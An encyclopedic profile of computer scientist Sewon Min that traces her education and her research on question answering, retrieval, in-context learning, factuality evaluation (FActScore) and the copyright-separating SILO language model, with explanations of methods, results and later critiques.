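# Sewon Min: education, research and appointments at UC Berkeley and Ai2

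## From Seoul National University to a PhD on question answering

Sewon Min is a computer scientist who studies how language models use the text they learn from. She teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where she is an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences. She is also a research scientist at a Seattle nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). She received her PhD from the University of Washington (UW) in 2024. On her home page, she says she aims to improve large language models, including their factuality and adaptability, through new architectures and training methods.

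### Some terms

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text or a missing one. Training sets the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers that store what the model has learned.

In question answering, a system answers questions asked in ordinary language. When the question comes with a text that contains the answer, researchers call the task reading comprehension. In open-domain question answering, the system has only a large collection of text, such as all of Wikipedia, so it must first find the relevant passages, a step called retrieval.

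A language model can use retrieval too, by consulting a searchable collection of text, called a datastore, while in use. A nonparametric language model, despite its name, combines learned parameters with a datastore when it makes predictions. In *Powering the Next Generation of AI*, a University of Washington article from January 2025, Min compares an ordinary model to someone who memorises every country's capital, and a nonparametric one to someone who looks a capital up. She gave another example to the ACM (2025), the main professional society for computing. She had asked ChatGPT, with search switched off, which restaurants in Seoul had three Michelin stars. It named two, but one had only two stars and the other had closed. With an up-to-date datastore, a model could have found a 2025 article naming the city's only three-star restaurant, Mingles.

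In-context learning means that a language model does a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. For instance, a user can have the model sort a film review by typing in a few reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and then adding the one to sort.

### Seoul, Seattle and two advisers

Min studied computer science and engineering at Seoul National University from March 2014 to August 2018 (Min, 2023). In the autumn of 2016, she went to the University of Washington as an exchange student and worked as a research assistant to two professors, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ali Farhadi. The stay lasted three months (Allen School, 2022).

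Her first papers came out of this connection. She wrote them with Minjoon Seo, a doctoral student of Hajishirzi and Farhadi who, according to Facebook Research's *Minjoon Seo*, worked on models that extract, look up and combine knowledge from text. Of their three joint papers from 2017 and 2018, two were about question answering and the third, *Neural Speed Reading via Skim-RNN*, was about making neural networks read faster. In the winter of 2017–18, Min interned at Salesforce Research under Caiming Xiong. She published a 2018 paper with Xiong, Victor Zhong and Richard Socher on answering questions from as little text as possible.

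Min started her PhD at UW in September 2018. According to the Allen School, Hajishirzi had "tried really hard" to get her back. Min said she did not need much persuading, because she wanted to continue working on question answering and considered Hajishirzi a world-leading expert in it. Hajishirzi had become a full-time member of the school's faculty only that July, after holding a research professorship in electrical engineering. The Allen School (2018) described Hajishirzi's goal as systems that can interpret and reason about data from several sources. Hajishirzi divided her time between her UW lab and Ai2, where she was a senior research manager by 2022.

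Luke Zettlemoyer became Min's second adviser. On his University of Washington page, he describes his field as empirical methods for natural language semantics, which roughly means using data to learn what language means. He also worked at Meta, where he was a research director by 2022. Min worked with researchers at Meta and Google during her PhD.

### DecompRC: splitting a question into steps

The 2018 paper with the Salesforce researchers had found that a single sentence was enough to answer most questions in the popular reading comprehension datasets. Harder questions, called multi-hop or multi-step, need facts from more than one paragraph. HotpotQA, a new dataset in 2018, offered many of them. Crowd workers looked at two Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a question meant to require both. In the standard test, a system receives the question, those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones.

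Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, presented a system for such questions, DecompRC. One of their examples asks which team "the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP" plays for, the MVP being the most valuable player of a basketball tournament. DecompRC handles it like this:

1. It marks three positions in the question: the start of the description of the player, its head word ("player") and its end.
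2. The marked stretch, with "the" changed to "which", becomes the first sub-question: which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP? A reading model that works on one paragraph at a time finds the answer, Buddy Hield.
3. The rest of the question, with that answer in the gap, becomes the second sub-question: which team does Buddy Hield play for? Another paragraph has the answer, the Sacramento Kings.

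The sub-questions are clumsy because the system copies them from the original instead of composing them. Composing a question word by word takes a lot of training data, and pointing at positions takes little. For a question of $n$ words, BERT, a language model from Google, turns each word into a vector of $h$ numbers, which together form a matrix $U$. A learned matrix $W$ then gives

$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}(UW),$$

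where $Y_{ij}$ is the probability that word $i$ is the $j$-th position wanted. The system picks the positions, in order, whose probabilities have the highest product. To train this part the team labelled only 400 questions by hand. Half were "bridging" questions like the one about Hield, and half were "intersection" questions, whose answer has to meet two separate conditions. Comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born earlier, needed no new labels.

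DecompRC tries different ways of splitting a question before settling on a question type. It answers the sub-questions for each split, and a scoring model then compares the answers and the evidence for them. F1, the usual measure, runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of the given answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. DecompRC reached an F1 of 70.6 on HotpotQA's development questions, compared with 63.6 when it had to choose the question type first.

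The main baseline was a BERT reader trained on HotpotQA without splitting the questions, which scored 67.1. DecompRC's lead of 3.5 points was modest, but it was the best published result at the time. A more telling test reversed 665 comparison questions, for example by changing "born earlier" to "born later", and gave credit only when both versions were answered correctly. DecompRC scored 55.8 and the BERT reader 19.3, so the BERT reader had often been right for reasons largely unrelated to the comparison.

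Min and colleagues also reported that their sub-questions were as effective as ones written by people. That holds for a version that used 400 labelled bridging questions, which scored 69.4 on a sample of only 50 questions, against 70.8 for human-written sub-questions. The version built into DecompRC used 200 and scored 65.4 on the same sample. The system also could not count, and it failed on questions that could not be split. For example, finding which country a Swiss mountain is in required a step that the question did not mention.

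### When one step is enough

The BERT reader scored 67.1 on the multi-step test even though it read each paragraph separately and could not combine information from two. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) took this up in a second paper at the same conference, *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, arguing that a question can be worded as two steps and still take only one to answer.

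Their example asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve.

People could take the same shortcut. The researchers gave graduate students 200 bridge questions (HotpotQA's name for questions whose two paragraphs share a linking entity) and withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs. The students still scored 82.1 F1, against 87.4 for another group who saw all the paragraphs. The team then checked 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 required two steps. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak to mislead anyone, as with the bonobo. Another 26 included conditions that a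 reader could skip, 8 were one-step questions, and 4 had faulty answers. Comparison questions were a better test, since the one-paragraph reader scored little above chance on those that clearly needed both facts.

So a high score on HotpotQA was weak evidence of multi-step reasoning. Jifan Chen and Greg Durrett independently reached similar conclusions about the dataset. The criticism applies less to DecompRC, because most of its lead over BERT was on questions that one-step readers did not reliably answer correctly. It scored 58.7 to BERT's 53.4 on those questions, and 84.3 to 83.0 on the rest.

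The benchmark was hard to repair. When the researchers swapped in irrelevant paragraphs chosen to fool the one-paragraph reader, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining on similar paragraphs brought it back to 60.1. They advised benchmark makers to find better decoys or to make systems search all of Wikipedia. With 500 retrieved paragraphs, the reader scored 39.1, and adding the two correct ones raised this to 53.1, so much of the difficulty in the second option lay in retrieval rather than reasoning. *MuSiQue* (2021), a later benchmark, instead joined single-step questions into chains and kept those that passed checks for connected reasoning.

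### AmbigQA: questions with more than one answer

The people who wrote HotpotQA's questions already had the answers in front of them, whereas people using a search engine don't know the answer and often ask vague questions without realizing it. "Current systems assume a well-defined user query and a single, definite answer," Min told the Allen School, but she thought human curiosity works differently.

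In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) turned this into a task. Given a question $q$, a system must produce a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$. Each $y_i$ is a plausible answer to $q$, and each $x_i$ rewords $q$ as little as possible to make $y_i$ the only right answer. The input does not specify $n$. If the question is when the first Harry Potter film came out, the system should give 4 November 2001 for the premiere in Leicester Square, London, and 16 November 2001 for the release in cinemas, with a reworded question for each.

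For data the team took 14,042 real Google queries from an existing benchmark, NQ-open, which assumed one answer per question. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every answer they could find. The headline finding was that more than half the questions were ambiguous, and the breakdown is worth having, since the share depends on how hard people looked. It was 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set, where two workers searched and a third checked their results. In the much larger training set, with one worker per question and no check, it was 47%. That puts the whole collection just under half, probably an underestimate. (The test set also contains more hard questions than the others.)

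In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was which event the question referred to, as with the film, at 39%. Unclear references to people or things accounted for 23%. For example, a question about Clay Matthews's career total of sacks, a statistic in American football, could refer to a father or his son, who share the name. Many of these ambiguities become apparent only after reading about the subject. A baseline system that judged whether a question was ambiguous from its wording alone was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common answer. The system's rewordings looked sensible but were often false, such as one that gave 2017 as the year a 2012 film was shot.

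The team's best system retrieved 100 passages, reranked them, generated a list of answers from the top ones and then reworded the question for each answer. On development questions with several answers, it scored 31.7 F1. About half of the answers it gave were right, but it found only a quarter of those it should have. It scored 8.0 on a stricter measure that also required the right changes of wording. Min and colleagues presented these low scores as a starting point. In a small sample, they also found that the system got 13 of 20 unambiguous questions right, a better rate than the best systems then managed on NQ-open as a whole. Systems may have been losing points on the older benchmark for valid answers that were not on its list.

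AmbigQA gives the user all the answers at once, which the team preferred to prolonging the search with clarifying questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) takes the opposite view and presents a dataset of 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question to put to the user. Researchers are still working on how to detect ambiguity. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions that are visibly vague from those whose ambiguity only someone with the relevant knowledge would notice.

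DecompRC and the AmbigQA baseline chained together specialised models, each trained for one job, but a single general language model can now do most of that work. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), one model answers the sub-questions of a MuSiQue question in order, inserting each answer into the next sub-question, much as DecompRC did with the answer "Buddy Hield". Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents an open research agent with 4 billion parameters, trained entirely in simulated search environments.

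## Research with Meta AI and Google during the PhD

Min also worked in industry for much of her PhD. In a short biography, she describes herself as a part-time visiting researcher at Meta AI, formerly Facebook AI Research. Her CV from near the end of the PhD (Min, 2023) lists three periods there, all hosted by Zettlemoyer: October 2019 to August 2020, April 2021 to March 2023, and June to December 2023. From September 2020 to March 2021, she was an intern and student researcher at Google under Kenton Lee and Kristina Toutanova. With them, she wrote *Joint Passage Ranking for Diverse Multi-Answer Retrieval* (2021), which continued her work on questions with several answers, the subject of AmbigQA.

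A few co-authors recur in the papers from these years. Mike Lewis and Wen-tau Yih worked at Meta, Danqi Chen was at Princeton, and Weijia Shi, like Min, was affiliated with both UW and Meta. Min was third of eight authors on *Dense Passage Retrieval* and first on the other three papers described here, though she led FActScore jointly with Kalpesh Krishna of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The collaboration continued after the PhD. Meta AI's page *Scott Wen-tau Yih* lists *ReasonIR*, an April 2025 paper that Yih wrote with Min, Zettlemoyer and others.

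### Dense Passage Retrieval: searching by meaning

In 2020 the standard tool for retrieval was BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. It works poorly when the wording differs. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* whose answer is in a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". Chen and Yih were the paper's last two authors.

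Their system, DPR, turns texts into vectors and compares those. One BERT network encodes the question $q$ as a list of 768 numbers, $E_Q(q)$, and a second encodes each passage $p$ as $E_P(p)$. The score of a passage is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\mathsf T} E_P(p).$$

Because DPR scores passages with an inner product, it can encode them all in advance. When a question arrives, it encodes only the question and looks up the passages with the highest scores. A network that read the question and the passage together could make finer judgements, but it would have to run 21 million times per question, once for every 100-word passage in Wikipedia.

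The two encoders have to learn to give a question and its answer passage similar vectors. For a question with one correct passage $p^+$ and $n$ wrong ones $p^-_1, \ldots, p^-_n$, training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}.$$

Most of the wrong passages required no search, because in a batch of 128 questions, the correct passage for one question serves as a wrong passage for the other 127. For each question, the team also added a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Adding these passages raised the share of development questions with an answer in the top 20 passages from 73.0% to 78.0%.

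On the test questions of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR scored 78.4% by this measure and BM25 scored 59.1%. Better retrieval also led to better answers, with 41.5% exactly correct using DPR and 32.6% using BM25 when each was paired with the same kind of reading model. DPR retrieved better on four of the five datasets. The exception was SQuAD, where it scored 63.2% to BM25's 68.8%, probably because people had written those questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

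Earlier systems had also searched with vectors. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, credits ORQA with the first win over BM25 in open-domain question answering. Lee, Toutanova and Ming-Wei Chang, soon to be Min's colleagues at Google, had published ORQA in 2019. ORQA needed an extra round of pretraining that took a lot of computation, while DPR did better on Natural Questions using only pairs of questions and passages. As few as 1,000 pairs were enough to overtake BM25. However, DPR's index took much longer to build than a keyword index. Encoding Wikipedia took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors and indexing the vectors took another 8.5, compared with about half an hour for a keyword index.

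In the same year, researchers combined DPR with models that write an answer instead of copying one from a passage. A team led by DPR co-author Patrick Lewis built one such system, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). People now use that name for almost any language model that uses retrieved text to answer.

### Do the examples in a prompt need correct labels?

By Min's second period at Meta, large language models could do many tasks through in-context learning. If the examples in a prompt work like a small training set, wrong labels should ruin the model's performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Lewis was one of the seven authors, and Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer were listed last.

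They gave each model 16 examples and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". The paper's count of 12 models comes from using six language models in two ways each. The "direct" method picks the label that is most likely given the input. The "channel" method, from an earlier paper by Min, picks the label that makes the input most likely. The models ranged from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. The 26 datasets covered classification and multiple choice, but limited resources meant the team ran the two biggest models on only six of them.

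Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even examples with all wrong labels usually led to much better scores than no examples. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from the examples in multiple choice, though it lost nearly 10 points in classification.

Other changes to the examples did more damage:

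- Swapping the inputs for random sentences from an unrelated collection cost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- Using random English words as labels cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method, and at most 2 with the channel method.
- Giving only the inputs, or only the labels, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse.

Min and colleagues concluded that the examples help mainly by showing the model the kind of input text, the possible answers and their format. The model then does the task using associations it learned in training, such as the one between praise and the word "positive". If learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels, they wrote, the models were not learning new tasks from the prompt.

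They did warn that averages could hide differences. On one financial news dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points. Min stated the finding more strongly in an abstract for Rising Stars, a 2022 programme for early-career researchers, writing that the model "does not benefit from the correctly paired training data".

### Replies to the study

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a direct reply that came within three months, measured how fast accuracy fell on 17 classification datasets as more of the labels were wrong. With the direct method, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. In a task with two labels, random labels are right half the time, so they would lower accuracy by roughly 15 points. The drop per percentage point was 0.815 points on a hate speech dataset and close to zero on some tasks. Many of the tasks with little or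 no loss were ones the model could barely do even with correct labels, so there was little accuracy to lose. The channel method also made models less sensitive to labels, which helps to explain why Min and colleagues had seen such small drops.

Wei and colleagues (2023) tested newer and larger models in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed the labels, so that every positive example was labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". A model that ignores the labels keeps its score, while one that follows them falls below chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, but small models hardly changed. The original GPT-3 models never dropped clearly below chance, and Wei and colleagues grouped even the largest with the small models, so their result fits with what Min's team had found on GPT-3. The results also suggest that size is not the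 only factor, because models further trained to follow instructions were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed ones.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) helps reconcile the findings by distinguishing between recognising a task, which a model can do with random labels, and learning a new link between inputs and labels, which it must do when the labels are arbitrary symbols. Only the second ability improved with larger models and more examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that models can learn truly new tasks from a prompt, but that preferences from their original training persist however many examples they see. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels hurt performance on almost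 every dataset when researchers picked examples that resembled the new input, as practical systems often do.

The broad claim that correct labels hardly matter has therefore not held up, but on familiar tasks, models do often get much of the benefit of examples from the examples' format, text and set of possible labels. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found the same pattern in models that take audio as input. Shuffling the labels did little harm except in speech recognition, where the "label" is a full transcript that a model cannot guess from the format. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed, since random labels sometimes have limited effects but models can also learn new input-label mappings and lose accuracy when the labels are wrong.

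### Filling a blank from a corpus

A standard language model chooses each next piece of text from a fixed list. It handles rare names poorly because it has to build them from several fragments that rarely appeared together in its training text. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced NPM, a model that replaces the list with a collection of text and fills a blank in a sentence with a phrase from that collection. Lewis was the third author and Yih the fifth.

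Take the sentence "Hagios Demetrios is located in ___". NPM converts the blank into two vectors, $\mathbf q^{\text{start}}$ and $\mathbf q^{\text{end}}$, one for each end of the missing phrase. It has already turned every word or word fragment $c_i$ in the corpus into a vector $\mathbf c_i$ that reflects its context. The score of a candidate phrase $v$ is a sum over all the places where it occurs:

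$$\mathrm{score}(v) = \sum_{i \le j,\; c_{i:j} = v} \left( e^{\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf q^{\text{start}}, \mathbf c_i)} + e^{\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf q^{\text{end}}, \mathbf c_j)} \right).$$

Here $c_{i:j}$ is the stretch of text from position $i$ to position $j$, and sim is again an inner product, scaled by the size of the vectors. One passage in the corpus describes Saint Demetrius as the patron saint of Thessaloniki, so NPM can fill the blank with "Thessaloniki" even if the word is rare. NPM's training resembles DPR's. The team blanked out phrases that also occurred elsewhere in the same batch, such as "the Seattle Seahawks", and trained the model to match each blank with the phrase's other occurrences.

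NPM has 354 million parameters. The team tested it on 16 tasks without training it for any of them. On nine classification tasks it averaged 76.4%, while GPT-3, with about 500 times as many parameters, averaged 69.5% in its better set-up. NPM had some advantage because it could use a suitable corpus, such as a collection of reviews when judging whether a review was positive, while GPT-3 had none. A version of GPT-2 that also used a corpus scored 73.4%.

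NPM's clearest gains were on rare words. Although it was trained only on English, it correctly translated 52.4% of names from English into languages with other alphabets. An English model 37 times its size, using BM25 retrieval, correctly translated 24.6%.

NPM is also easy to update without retraining. When the team replaced its 2019 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2022, accuracy on facts that had changed rose from 2.9% to 17.5%. The same approach also worked for T5, an ordinary language model, which reached 20.1% when given passages from BM25. The ability to update a model by editing a collection of text became central to Min's later work on SILO, a model that keeps copyrighted text in a datastore.

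NPM was far from a practical chatbot. It could fill in blanks but not write, and its vectors for English Wikipedia alone took up 1.4 terabytes on disk. On one classification task, it ran at about a fifth of the speed of an ordinary model of the same size. For factual questions, it still relied on a keyword search method, BM25, to first narrow Wikipedia down to three passages. Without that step, its accuracy on one test fell from 34.5% to 16.1%.

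### FActScore: counting the facts in a biography

NPM's answers were short enough to mark right or wrong. Chatbots write whole paragraphs in which true and false statements sit side by side, and Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a way to grade these. Lewis and Yih were again co-authors. The method splits a text $y$ into a list $A_y$ of "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a trusted source $C$. The text's score is the share that the source supports:

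$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts that it does not decline to answer.

Suppose a model writes: "Mary I, daughter of Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn, became Queen of England in 1553." This sentence makes four claims: her father was Henry VIII, her mother was Anne Boleyn, she became Queen of England, and this happened in 1553. Her mother was Catherine of Aragon, so three of the four are true and the sentence scores 75%, rather than the zero it would get if marked as a whole.

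The team asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to check the facts against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Perplexity's citations were little help in spotting its errors, because they appeared in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

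Min has often been associated with a figure from one of her talks, which the ACM asked her about in its 2025 interview: chatbots make factual errors up to 42% of the time when they write biographies. The figure is 100 minus ChatGPT's score of 58.3, and it measures the share of individual statements, not of biographies. About 32 of the 42 points were statements that Wikipedia did not support. The other 10 were statements that the checkers marked as irrelevant, mostly because they built on an earlier error. The figure also depends on the people chosen. The sample deliberately mixed famous and obscure people, and ChatGPT's score ranged from 80% for the best known to 16% for the most obscure. Min told the ACM that models memorise facts that appear often in their training data, and produce plausible inventions about people who rarely appear in it. The measurement dates from early 2023, so it describes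 a version of ChatGPT that was two years old at the time of the interview.

To avoid paying human graders, the team automated the scoring. InstructGPT splits the biography into facts, a retriever finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model classifies each fact as true or false. One variant also uses NPM to estimate how likely the fact's words are, and accepts the fact only if it passes both checks. The best variant for each system came within 2 points of the human score, but no single variant was best for all three systems. The variant that was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity. The team used the automatic version to grade 6,500 biographies written by 12 models and by people. Every model scored well below the human-written biographies. GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT but gave far more facts, 61 per biography against 37.

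### How others have criticised and revised FActScore

Checking facts one at a time misses errors in how they fit together. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that models often combine true facts about different people with the same name into one false biography. Their revised metric, D-FActScore, gave four open models scores more than 10% lower than FActScore did. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) extended this work to stories, with a benchmark of summaries in which each claim is correct but the overall narrative is not. FActScore also breaks up each sentence separately, so a fact may begin with "he" without identifying the person, and *VeriFact* (2025) reports many incomplete facts as a result.

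A model can also raise its score without becoming more accurate. *Core* (2024) found that obvious or repeated statements inflate FActScore and similar metrics. It proposed a filter that counts only informative, distinct claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant statements also raise scores, since removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. The human version of FActScore counts irrelevant facts against a model, but the automatic version checks only whether each fact is true. Google's SAFE, a successor, added a relevance check. VeriScore, a later metric, dropped that check because it had thrown out too many claims worth checking.

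This matters more now that developers use such scores to train models as well as to grade them. Amatya and colleagues retrained one model with five published methods for improving factuality, several of which reward supported claims. None of the methods significantly improved the model's overall results on a common set of tests.

Min and colleagues acknowledged that FActScore ignores what a text leaves out, so a model can score well by saying little. They advised reporting the number of facts and refusals alongside the score. *Beyond Precision* (2026) goes further by building a list of facts that a good answer should contain, weighting them by importance, and measuring how many the answer covers.

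No later metric has settled how to measure factual accuracy automatically. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), Godbole and Jia compared five leading automatic metrics on 11 datasets and found that the metrics disagreed with one another and often misjudged how well systems did. The biographies that Min's team paid freelancers to check remain a standard test for new metrics. *TriQua* (2026), which splits text into more structured claims, relied mainly on them for testing because few other datasets have human judgements of individual facts and new ones are expensive to make.

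## The dissertation and the awards it received

Min's dissertation, *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (2024), combines most of this work into a single argument about how language models should use the text they learn from. Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer chaired the committee. Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025) published an 86-page version under the same title in *Computational Linguistics* in December 2025.

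### The argument

Min starts from her study of random labels in prompts, which led her to conclude that training data "almost entirely" determines what a model can do from examples. Her earlier system MetaICL used this idea by giving a language model extra training on many tasks. Each training item was laid out like a prompt, with several worked examples followed by a new input whose label the model had to predict. The model then used examples better on tasks it had never seen.

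If so much depends on the training text, a model could use a datastore of that text and need fewer parameters. Developers could then choose which text to train the model on and which to keep only in the datastore. It is easy to delete a document from a datastore, but very hard to remove its influence from a model's parameters. Min therefore proposes training only on text that anyone may use and keeping copyrighted text in the datastore.

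The claim about prompts is the weakest part of the argument. The introduction to the journal version still states that models perform "equally well" with random labels, although later studies qualified this finding. The rest of the argument does not depend on that claim, because a datastore can supply facts that a model never memorised, however in-context learning works.

### Why she wants more than ready-made retrieval

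Most developers who give a language model a datastore now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Min counts RAG as one kind of nonparametric model. But in the Allen School's 2025 article *‘Bold,’ ‘positive’ and ‘unparalleled’*, she objected that people mostly plug together "an off-the-shelf retrieval model and an off-the-shelf LM" without training the model. She said that in her own research she advocates new architectures and training methods that make better use of the datastore.

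Min and colleagues describe problems with combining a ready-made retriever and language model. The model's input fits only a limited number of passages, and frequent retrieval slows the model down. If the retriever picks a bad passage, the error carries over to the language model. Language models without suitable training may also ignore useful passages or be distracted by wrong ones.

In-Context Pretraining, a 2023 project by Weijia Shi, Min and others, is one remedy that doesn't change the architecture. It put related training documents next to each other, so that the model learned to use one document when predicting the next. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters became better at answering questions from retrieved text. Min's NPM was a bigger change because it put no passages into the input. But it needs a vector for every token (a word or word fragment) instead of one for every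 passage, which means 100 times as many vectors if passages are 100 tokens long.

The journal version acknowledges that nonparametric models have changed little beyond retrieval augmentation, so the field has largely stayed with the approach Min wanted to improve.

### SILO: separating text by legal risk

*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) applied the argument to copyright. Min's joint first author, Suchin Gururangan, was also a doctoral student at UW. He had worked on models made up of experts, each trained on a different kind of text.

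The team began by collecting text that it considered low-risk. The resulting Open License Corpus has 228 billion tokens from 17 sources:

- About 31 billion tokens are in the public domain, mostly court decisions and other legal text, plus some old books.
- Another 68 billion come from material under permissive software licences, mostly computer code.
- The remaining 129 billion, including Wikipedia, have licences that require credit to the author. The team left these out of its main model because nobody knows what proper credit from a language model would look like.

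The Open License Corpus lacks variety more than size. It has only 2.9 billion tokens from books and 0.2 billion from news. The Pile, a widely used training set with a lot of copyrighted text, has 332 billion tokens, 47 billion of them from books.

To measure the effect, the team compared its model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, with Pythia, a model of about the same size trained on the Pile. The measure was perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts a text $x_1, \ldots, x_N$:

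$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means a model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Across 14 kinds of text, the low-risk model averaged 17.3 and Pythia averaged 11.4. The two were nearly even on court opinions, at 5.7 and 5.6, and the low-risk model did slightly better on old books. On news, it scored 23.3 to Pythia's 12.0.

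SILO is designed to close this gap with a datastore of higher-risk text, and the team tested two ways of using it. One, retrieval in context, works like ordinary RAG. A BM25 keyword search finds the passage most similar to the text so far, and the model reads that passage before predicting the next token.

The alternative, kNN-LM, is a 2020 method by Urvashi Khandelwal, Zettlemoyer, Lewis and others. For every token $v$ in the datastore $\mathcal D$, it stores a vector for $k$, the text just before that token. Given new text $x$, it looks for similar contexts and checks which tokens followed them:

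$$P_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{(k,v)\in\mathcal D,\; v=y} e^{-d(\mathrm{Enc}(k),\,\mathrm{Enc}(x))}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Enc}$ turns a text into a vector and $d$ is the distance between two vectors, so the closest contexts count most. (The SILO paper prints the formula without the exponential, apparently by mistake.) SILO then mixes the result with the language model's own prediction, using a fixed weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

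$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x).$$

The team tested both methods on eight kinds of text that the training corpus covered poorly or not at all. These are the perplexities:

| Text | SILO, no datastore | SILO, retrieval in context | SILO, kNN-LM | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
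| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, kNN-LM closed about 90% of the gap with Pythia, and retrieval in context closed 27%. The 90% figure, the paper's headline result, depends heavily on news, emails and clinical notes, where SILO overtook Pythia by a wide margin. On the four kinds of text where SILO still trailed, kNN-LM closed about 55% of the gap. It helped least with books, closing only 28%. Several of the copyright lawsuits that prompted the work concern books.

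The set-up also favoured SILO. The team built a separate datastore for each kind of text, so SILO used other news articles when predicting news. Pythia had no datastore, and it beat SILO when the team gave it one. But besides lowering perplexity, the datastore raised SILO's average accuracy on ten classification tasks from 57.0% to 71.1%, compared with 70.8% for Pythia.

Most of the remaining gap came from SILO's parameters. When the team replaced the part that makes the model's own predictions with Pythia, results improved a lot, whereas using Pythia to encode the text helped only a little. Results also kept improving as the datastore grew towards a billion tokens, but a larger datastore slowed SILO, which was already considerably slower than an ordinary model. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) pointed to another limit of kNN-LM, which helps with recall much more than with reasoning.

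SILO was unfinished by Min's own standard. It used kNN-LM, an add-on that requires no extra training, so the language model was never trained to work with the datastore. Min and colleagues listed such training as future work.

### One copyrighted book in SILO

The team used books including *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* to demonstrate SILO.

The novel is under copyright, so it is not in the Open License Corpus and was not used to train SILO's parameters. The team took it from Books3, a collection of mostly copyrighted books, and put it in the datastore.

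SILO then had to predict text from the sixth novel, including the name of the place in a sentence about a mass breakout. The closest context in the datastore was a passage in the fourth novel where Sirius Black recalls who had him sent to prison. The next word there is "Azkaban", the name of the wizards' prison, which was also the correct word in the sixth novel.

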